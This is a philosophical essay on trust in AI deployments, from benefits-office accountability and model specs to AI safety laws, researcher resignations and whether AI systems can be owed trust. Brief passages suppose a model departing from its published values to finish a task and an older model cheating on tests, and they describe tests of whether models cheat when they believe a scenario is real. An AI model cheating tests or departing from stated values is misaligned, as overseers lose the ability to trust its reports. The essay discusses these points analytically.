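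According to Douglas and colleagues, the responsibilities of decision-makers can prevent dependence from becoming domination. But if nobody can enforce those responsibilities, the claimant still relies on the office's good conduct. She would be better protected if she had the right to know that the office used a model and to appeal to someone who can reverse the decision.

The model affects workers too. Caseworkers who stop reading medical letters closely may lose the skill. They would then be worse at catching the model's mistakes but would still take the blame for them. Other workers label the data that developers use to train their models. On Phillips's principle, the developer owes these workers fair treatment because it has accepted their work.

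Phillips's principle may also cover claimants. If the office lets the developer train its model on 50,000 old claims, the developer has accepted something of value from the people who made them. It arguably owes them something in return, such as a model that works properly on cases like theirs. A developer that used no claim records would still have a duty not to harm claimants, but that duty would not come from Phillips's principle.

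### Scoring the system and the organisation together

Roger Mayer helped devise the model of trustworthiness as ability, benevolence and integrity. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer apply it to an AI system together with the organisation that uses it. They warn that describing software as if it had a mind hides what people contribute. In the benefits office, ability would include the caseworkers' skill at catching errors as well as the AI system's accuracy.

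An office's benevolence is harder to judge when it has no personal relationship with claimants. Singh and Mayer borrow an idea from research on trust in the US federal government, and ask whether the trustee cares about "me and people like me". Benevolence in this sense can differ from integrity. If a bank's model favours married couples for mortgages, a married couple who think this unfair may judge it benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity.

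Their scorecard pairs each of the three qualities with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, which gives twelve sets of questions. For the benefits office, these might include whether the model can present its criteria in words claimants understand, and whether it checks for circumstances that would excuse a gap in someone's records. An integrity question would be whether anyone keeps changing the groups in a fairness test until the results look good.

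Singh and Mayer suggest adding up the answers. On a 12-point scale, an office with full marks for ability and integrity and none for benevolence could score 8, the same as an office with moderate marks for all three. Claimants would want to know which kind of office they were dealing with, so the office should publish the separate answers. Singh and Mayer also define trustworthiness as the trustor's own evaluation. An office that hid its mistakes well could earn full marks from claimants, so someone with access to its records should fill in the scorecard too.

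They add that greater ability can reduce trust. If an office uses AI to catch people who break the rules, those who expect to suffer from the system will trust it less the better it works. A fraudster's dislike of an accurate fraud detector is not evidence that the detector is untrustworthy. But an honest claimant may also be afraid if she thinks the office wants excuses to refuse people, because a more capable model would find more excuses.

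### Are published principles promises?

The developer of the office's model may have published principles for how its models should behave. These can be treated as a promise only if someone can say what the company committed to do and complain if it doesn't do it. Douglas and colleagues mention a clear example, Microsoft's commitment to pay users' legal costs if work they create with GitHub Copilot or its Azure OpenAI Service infringes copyright. It specifies who will benefit, what they will get and when.

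OpenAI's Model Spec is much less definite. OpenAI called it a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). When the company revised the Spec in October, it called it "our public description of how we want our models to behave" in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revised Spec rests on five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide and act for themselves, and show care.

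According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. This would cover the claimant, although she never uses the model. But the Spec also lets application developers direct the model within OpenAI's limits, and users direct it within the developers' limits. The claimant gives no instructions, so she depends on how much weight the model gives to care when the office wants speed.

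A company can describe how it wants its models to behave without promising that they will behave that way. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also reads the document as a statement of OpenAI's aspirations. He finds it similar to the previous version and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help in difficult cases. The benefits office would most need to know what to expect in those difficult cases.

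OpenAI does make some commitments itself. It says that it sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, so it would break its word if it secretly trained them to a different standard. On Clark's account, a company that invites people to rely on it must take care not to invite more reliance than it can honour. By this standard, OpenAI's admission about its current models counts in its favour.

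Whether the model itself is committed to the values is a separate question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the Spec now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". The name may lead readers to think of the values as GPT's own, but it is not evidence that they are. A model could describe the Spec perfectly and still depart from it when doing so helped it finish a task.

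Anthropic's constitution, which refers to Claude's "ethical character", comes closest to presenting a company's principles as the system's own. It may commit Anthropic to training Claude in a certain way, but it does not commit Claude to anything. Similarly, parents who write down the values they hope their daughter will hold commit themselves to raising her in a certain way, without making a promise on her behalf. What they write is evidence about them, and if she comes to hold those values, the evidence will be her conduct.

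Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that Microsoft had not used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore could not yet be a promise about existing models or a commitment by the models themselves.

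Testers could check these rules more easily than a value such as care. They could give a model a benefits claim that it can't finish without opening medical records it has no permission to see, and find out whether it stops. If Microsoft adopted the rule and advertised that its models follow it, a benefits office that bought a model could fairly treat the rule as a promise.

### What outsiders can check

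Bareis argues that users cannot inspect everyone behind an AI system, from engineers to data workers and platform owners, so they need public institutions to vouch for it. Customers may not demand enough openness themselves. In a German study he cites, people valued explanations from AI assistants, but barely enough to offset a price of 1.99 euros a month. Benefit claimants are not the developer's customers, so they cannot push for openness through what they buy.

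Three US states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
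| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

A published framework lets outsiders compare what a company said it would do with what they later learn it did. The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars and caps the fine for a first violation at 1 million dollars. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company covered, so damage to its reputation may deter a company more than the fine.

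Audits could reveal more, since an auditor can examine things a company does not publish. But O'Neill's warnings about audit apply here too. If auditors mainly check that the right documents exist, companies will become good at producing those documents.

These laws would do little for the claimant, because a wrongly refused benefit is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. The EU's AI Act is more relevant because it lists access to essential services among its high-risk uses. But The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Bareis adds that heavy lobbying by technology companies, which he puts at over 97 million euros a year in Brussels, can lead people to distrust the rules meant to reassure them.

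### The resignations of autumn 2026

Employees see things that a published framework leaves out. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described the case and reported the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk.

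By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned as well and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

Giving up a job to deliver a warning is good evidence that someone is sincere, but they can still be mistaken. People who resign are also not typical of the staff, although some who stay may quietly share their worries. Robinson's criticism bears more directly on whether outsiders can trust what a company tells them, because he knew how OpenAI produced its safety reports. But a "broken" culture might be hurried, careless or dishonest, which are different failings. An account of a particular test that OpenAI skipped would be stronger evidence. OpenAI's reply is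 just as general, and would be more convincing if the company named a release it had delayed and explained why.

Hubinger's candid estimate counts somewhat in favour of Anthropic's honesty, because a company that wanted to hide the danger would hardly want a senior researcher to give it. It does not answer Coxon's complaint, which is about conduct. A man who tells his neighbours that his bonfire has a one in ten chance of burning down the street is being honest, but he still should not light it. An AI company might reply that its rivals would create a greater danger if it held back, but every rival can say the same, and outsiders cannot easily test the claim. Hubinger's judgement that current models are low-risk is a better answer, because independent testers can check at least part of it.

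On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many safety-minded employees followed his advice, the public would get a clear warning, but the companies would lose the people most likely to object from inside. California's whistleblower protection gives employees another option, since someone who reports a danger and keeps her job can see whether the company acts on it.

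## Whether anyone can be owed trust, and whether a machine can

Employees who resign over safety ask the public to believe them, and so do the companies they leave. Saying that the public owes either of them trust might mean that the trust would be well placed, that the public has a right to expect honesty from that party, or that the party has a claim to the public's trust and is wronged by doubt. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

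A homeowner's trust in a sound lock is well placed, at least in the sense that people trust things. But if the lock jams, she can complain only to the people who made or fitted it, and if she replaces it because of a groundless worry, she does not wrong the lock.

A furniture shop that keeps its promise of refunds also deserves trust, and a customer who returns a broken chair has a right to her money. She would have the same right if the shop were dishonest, although her trust would then be misplaced. Even an honest shop has no claim to the trust of passers-by. Someone who wrongly doubts its promise and buys a chair elsewhere costs the shop a sale but does not wrong it, though she might wrong the owners by telling everyone they are thieves.

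Suppose money disappears from the shop's till, and a stranger nearby truthfully says he did not take it. The shopkeeper has entrusted nothing to him and he has promised her nothing, so she can expect only the honesty and decency she may expect of anyone. Yet if she disbelieves him because of his accent, he has a grievance. The lock could never have one, and the shop does not have one when a customer goes elsewhere.

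### Pressure and duty

*The Duty to Trust and the Duty to be Trustful* (Origgi, 2009) describes two pressures that come with trust. We feel we should trust someone who asks us to, and that we should not let down someone who trusts us. People who resist these pressures may feel ashamed, and those they disappoint may resent them. Origgi argues that neither pressure is enough to create a duty.

In one of her examples, Bill introduces his fiancée to his family, and his mother tells him that she trusts him not to marry someone so ill-bred. Bill may dread letting her down, but he has no duty to give up the woman he loves. In another invented case, President Obama tells Congress that he will not take a hard line on Iran because he trusts its president, who has assured him that the nuclear programme is over. Congress should ask for evidence, however frank the two presidents' conversation was.

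Baier proposed that a morally decent relationship of trust should be able to survive each side learning what the other is relying on. A marriage fails this test if the husband trusts his wife to stay and is relying on her fear of him. Origgi thinks the test is too weak, because Bill's mother could state her reasons openly and sincerely. Origgi adds that both sides must think those reasons worth endorsing.

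This addition explains why Bill is free to marry, but it is too strict for ordinary dealings. A plumber who has taken a deposit must finish the job, whatever he thinks of the customer's reasons for choosing him. Origgi also says that much depends on what the parties have already committed to, which better explains the plumber's duty. In the opposite case, from *Data over dialogue* (2025), someone trusts a dermatologist friend to remove their wisdom teeth. The friend has not offered and lacks the skill, so their trust does not oblige her to do it.

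According to *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025), someone who accepts trust can in return expect the trustor to stop interfering, checking and asking for reassurance. A patient who has agreed to an operation, for example, should not ring the surgeon every hour to ask how she is preparing. This entitles the surgeon only to some room to work, since she had no claim to be chosen in the first place.

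Origgi also thinks the pressure to trust is easier to resist than the pressure to honour trust. Trusting someone makes us vulnerable, so self-protection gives us a reason to refuse. When someone already trusts us, we have power over them, and refusing to honour that trust means disregarding their needs.

### The wrong of being disbelieved

People whom others disbelieve out of prejudice seem to have a real claim to trust. On Fricker's view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* wronged Tom Robinson as someone who knew what had happened, because their prejudice led them to give him less credibility than he deserved. She calls this *testimonial injustice*, and it suggests that the jurors had a duty to believe him and were not merely entitled to.

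Distrust can also wrong people who have said nothing. D'Cruz discusses an essay by the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who wrote that black men in America rarely enjoy the "public trust", which people have when strangers in many settings regard them as morally decent. Thomas had sometimes looked over his shoulder for the danger a white person was reacting to, then realised that the person was reacting to him. D'Cruz thinks all decent people are entitled to this kind of trust.

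A person under suspicion may find it difficult to dispel. A shopper who zips up his bag and keeps his hands in view may look like a thief trying to seem honest. If he protests, the staff can deny suspecting him, and if he puts up with the suspicion, he may lose some self-respect. Distrust can also confirm itself. Someone who cannot prove himself whatever he does has less reason to try, and people who distrust him may take even his good conduct for a trick.

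D'Cruz's remedy is *humble trust*, which begins with doubt about one's own feelings. A shopkeeper who feels uneasy about a customer should ask where the unease comes from. She should also be curious about who might respond well to trust, and try not to distrust people who deserve better. The same doubt applies to warm feelings, so humble trust would not have required anyone to invest with Bernie Madoff. But Morin-Martel (2026), in *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude*, notes that humble trust can mean trusting beyond the evidence when we realise our reluctance may come from prejudice.

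### Two kinds of respect

Morin-Martel explains why being distrusted hurts with a distinction the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. *Recognition respect* is the respect we owe every person, whatever their character. A court shows it by giving a fair hearing to a defendant everyone believes is guilty. *Appraisal respect* is a high opinion of someone's character or conduct. People have to earn it, and we can be wrong to give it.

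"Full-blooded" trust, in Morin-Martel's sense, rests on a belief that the other person is trustworthy, and it always involves appraisal respect. If a close friend will not confide in us, we usually complain that she thinks too little of us after all these years, not that she fails to see us as moral agents.

We can trust someone and respect their character without respecting them as an agent who makes their own choices. Morin-Martel imagines a man who trusts his sister to look after their ageing parents because he thinks women are naturally kind and patient. He thinks highly of her, but he never thinks to ask whether she wants to do it. The philosopher Marc Cohen holds that trust is valuable because it treats the trustee as an agent who can act on commitments. The brother's trust is a good counterexample to the claim that trust always treats people this way.

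Appraisal respect matters morally because we need other people's good opinion to sustain our own self-respect. People denied trust because of a stigma therefore lose something valuable through no fault of their own. This is a good reason to remove the stigma, but it does not mean that each of us owes every stranger a high opinion of their character, since we may know nothing about it.

We do owe the stranger recognition respect, and we can give it while distrusting them. In Origgi's example, airport security officers search us because they do not trust us, although we trust them to protect us. We do not expect them to believe we are innocent, but we expect them to keep a proper distance and be considerate. She calls this "respectful distrust".

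### Whether trust can be a duty

Suppose colleagues accuse your friend of a serious mistake at work, and she tells you she did not make it. She wants you to believe her, not merely to act as if she were innocent. Hieronymi (2008) argues in *The Reasons of Trust* that your reason for believing her cannot be that friendship requires it or that your doubts would hurt her. Those considerations show that it would be good to trust her, but they have no bearing on whether she made the mistake. You trust her less the more you need them to overcome your doubts.

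People can still decide to act in a trusting way. In one drama class exercise, a student falls backwards for the others to catch. She may let herself fall for the sake of the group even if she doubts that they will catch her. Hieronymi calls this *entrusting* and distinguishes it from full trust, in which the student believes that they will catch her. If Hieronymi is right, a duty could require us to entrust something to someone, or to look again at the evidence, but nobody could comply with an order to trust fully.

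Simpson agrees that withholding trust can be a slight, but argues that trust should normally follow the evidence. He discusses Lydgate, a doctor in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, whom the town suspects of taking a bribe. Two acquaintances wait for proof, while his friend Dorothea believes in him at once. Her loyalty is attractive, but she also has evidence, because she knows his character. She could not have owed a stranger the same confidence.

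People may also protect themselves. A woman driving alone at night does not owe a lift to a man at the roadside, even if he is harmless and her refusal hurts his feelings. She can refuse without thinking badly of him, because declining to trust someone is not the same as distrusting them.

A more modest duty is to avoid distrusting people without reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds something like this about testimony. He thinks we owe speakers a proper assessment of what they say and how well placed they are to say it, but not belief, because we cannot see all their evidence. Kelp and Simion reply that someone's word is usually reason enough to believe them unless there is some ground for doubt. Tom Robinson's jurors did not meet either standard.

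The modest duty also explains a case that a duty to trust cannot. Suppose a security guard follows a customer around a shop only because of the customer's race, and the customer turns out to be a thief. The guard has still wronged him by denying him the fair judgement he was owed, even though he did not deserve to be trusted.

Statistics would rarely excuse the guard. If 2 per cent of customers in one group steal and 1 per cent in another, a guard who follows everyone in the first group will follow 98 honest people for every two thieves. A shop worried about theft could protect itself without singling anyone out by checking every customer's bag at the door.

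### Trust that aims to improve someone

Therapeutic trust, such as lending a car to an unreliable teenager, is given before there is evidence that the person is trustworthy. H. J. N. Horsburgh, who developed the idea from Gandhi's writings, thought that people need others' trust in order to mature morally. Simpson repeats Holton's example of a shopkeeper who puts a man convicted of petty theft in charge of the till without knowing whether he will steal. If every employer waited for proof of his honesty, he would never have a chance to provide it.

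Trusting someone despite doubts can work by giving them an opportunity to behave well and a reason to want to. Hieronymi points out that much depends on whether the person thinks the doubts are reasonable. A man who has stolen before may be grateful for the chance and try to justify it, but an honest man would be insulted to learn that his employer was treating the job as moral training.

Morin-Martel argues that therapeutic trust lacks appraisal respect. For example, Omar lets his daughter Sarah have the house for the weekend and tells her he trusts her not to hold a party, though her record gives him no reason to believe she won't. His words are mildly deceptive, because they will probably have more effect if she thinks he means them. He could avoid the deception by saying he has doubts and would like her to prove him wrong, which might work nearly as well.

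It is hard to see how anyone could have a general claim to therapeutic trust. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a bishop's silver, and the bishop saves him from prison by pretending it was a gift, then gives him two candlesticks as well. Simpson rightly describes this as going beyond anything one could expect. Parents may owe their children some trust of this kind, because helping them grow up is part of a parent's job. The bishop risked his own silver, but D'Cruz warns that we have less right to take such risks when they fall on people more vulnerable than we are.

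### Applying the three claims to AI

Trust in an AI system is well placed when the system is trustworthy, whether or not anyone has an obligation to anyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether an accurate classifier of skin moles counts as trustworthy. If it does, a patient's trust in it is well placed in the same way as a homeowner's trust in a good lock.

The patient has a right to expect careful work only if someone has an obligation to provide it. *Data over dialogue* says that when she trusts an AI system, this obligation falls on "seemingly anyone but the AI system". An AI agent that understood what people expected of it, and treated this as a reason to act, might one day be an exception. But the clinic already owes the patient careful work because it invited her to rely on its software, and it would still owe her this if an AI agent came to have obligations of its own.

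How much she may expect depends on what the clinic and the developer offered. If she sends a photograph of a rash to a program that sorts moles, she is expecting something they didn't offer, like a patient who wants a dermatologist to pull a tooth. A company whose chatbot readily answers questions on any subject has invited much more reliance.

An AI system can be owed trust only if people can wrong it. This might require feelings, or it might be enough to have aims and respond to reasons. Taking offence is not a good test. Morin-Martel describes a woman called Hannah who believes that her partner Rosie is faithful but sometimes checks Rosie's phone, much as an anxious person goes back to check the oven. Rosie can take offence, unlike an oven, but Hannah would arguably wrong her even if Rosie never found out. A chatbot can also write that it feels hurt whether or not it feels anything.

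### If people can wrong an AI system

If people can wrong some AI systems, those systems might be owed something like recognition respect, which does not depend on good conduct. Full trust would still depend on how they behave, since a system, like a person, could matter morally and also be a habitual liar.

Monitoring such a system would not in itself wrong it. Airport officers search passengers without insulting them, and accountants accept that auditors will read their work. The case for checking an AI agent is at least as strong, as long as researchers know so little about its motives and it can do great harm.

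The duty not to distrust without reason would apply, however. If an agent reported that a nurse had entered the wrong dose, the clinic should check the record before assuming that the agent was confused. It should also judge each model by its own conduct. If an older model often cheated in tests and its successor rarely did, holding the older model's record against the newer one would be unfair as well as mistaken. But what one copy of a model does is good evidence about identical copies, in a way that one person's crime is not evidence about people who look like him.

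If an AI system can be owed trust, some present practices would need more justification. Testers put models into invented situations to see whether they will cheat when they think the situation is real. We would want a good reason before deceiving an employee this way. Protecting the public may well be a good enough reason, but the testers would have to consider whether a less deceptive test would do.

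### If they cannot

Suppose instead that nobody can wrong an AI system. Then a patient who prefers a doctor's opinion is not being unfair to the software, however accurate it is. A company that urged her to give its AI a fair chance might be right that she would benefit, but it would be wrong to say she owed the AI that chance.

Distrusting the system might still wrong people. A doctor who ignores an accurate warning because she dislikes computers fails her patient. A woman who writes English badly might use a chatbot to describe her illness truthfully in a benefits claim. If the caseworker disbelieves her because the prose sounds machine-written, he gives her less credibility than she deserves, much as Fricker's prejudiced hearers do.

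A clinic therefore has reason to check the system's record and follow up its warnings whether or not people can wrong the system. It owes this care to its patients and staff, and if people can wrong the system, it may owe some of it to the system too.

Therapeutic trust is a poor model for dealing with AI in both cases. A teenager who behaves well with the car remembers it, but a model that keeps no memory of a task, and whose developer does not train it on the result, is unchanged by it. If the developer did train it on the result, any improvement would come from the training rather than the trust. A company that gives an agent wider permissions as its record improves is following the evidence. A company that gives an unproven agent access to medical records in the hope of improving it risks its patients' privacy, whereas Hugo's bishop risked only what was his.

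### Trustworthiness owed to the weaker party

*Trust from Ethical Point of View* (2024) holds that people have a moral duty to be trustworthy but none to trust others. The difference matters most when one side has much more power. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier observed that trust has long coexisted with inequality that people deliberately created and maintained. She thought this might partly justify decent people's suspicion of calls for a climate of trust. She warned that exploitation can go unnoticed for years "because it is bland and friendly". A polite chatbot could hide a company's bad conduct in the same way.

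Distrust can also protect people with little power. D'Cruz discusses Meena Krishnamurthy's study of Martin Luther King, who did not trust white moderates to bring about racial justice. King thought they had the right reasons to act and did not wish black Americans ill, but that fear and inertia would keep them passive. Krishnamurthy reads his distrust as a safeguard against tyranny, because it gave people a reason to resist without waiting for the moderates.

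On this view, a benefits office or an AI company owes trustworthiness to the people who depend on it, but they do not owe it trust in return, even if it asks for it. Origgi's asymmetry supports this, since the stronger party risks less by honouring trust than the weaker party risks by giving it.

The weaker party still has duties, such as not lying on a claim form, and may also need the stronger party's trust. A claimant whose pain does not show on any scan depends on the office to take her word seriously. The office then owes her a fair hearing as well as honesty, though it may check what she says.

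If people can wrong AI systems, developers also have duties of this kind towards the systems they build. A developer can copy, retrain or delete a model, which is more power than any employer has over its staff. The developer might therefore have to be honest with the model and keep any promises made to it, even while having good reason not to trust it. But an AI agent can also have power over people, for instance when it decides which patients a clinic sees first. The clinic owes those patients trustworthy treatment, and so does the agent if it can owe anything.
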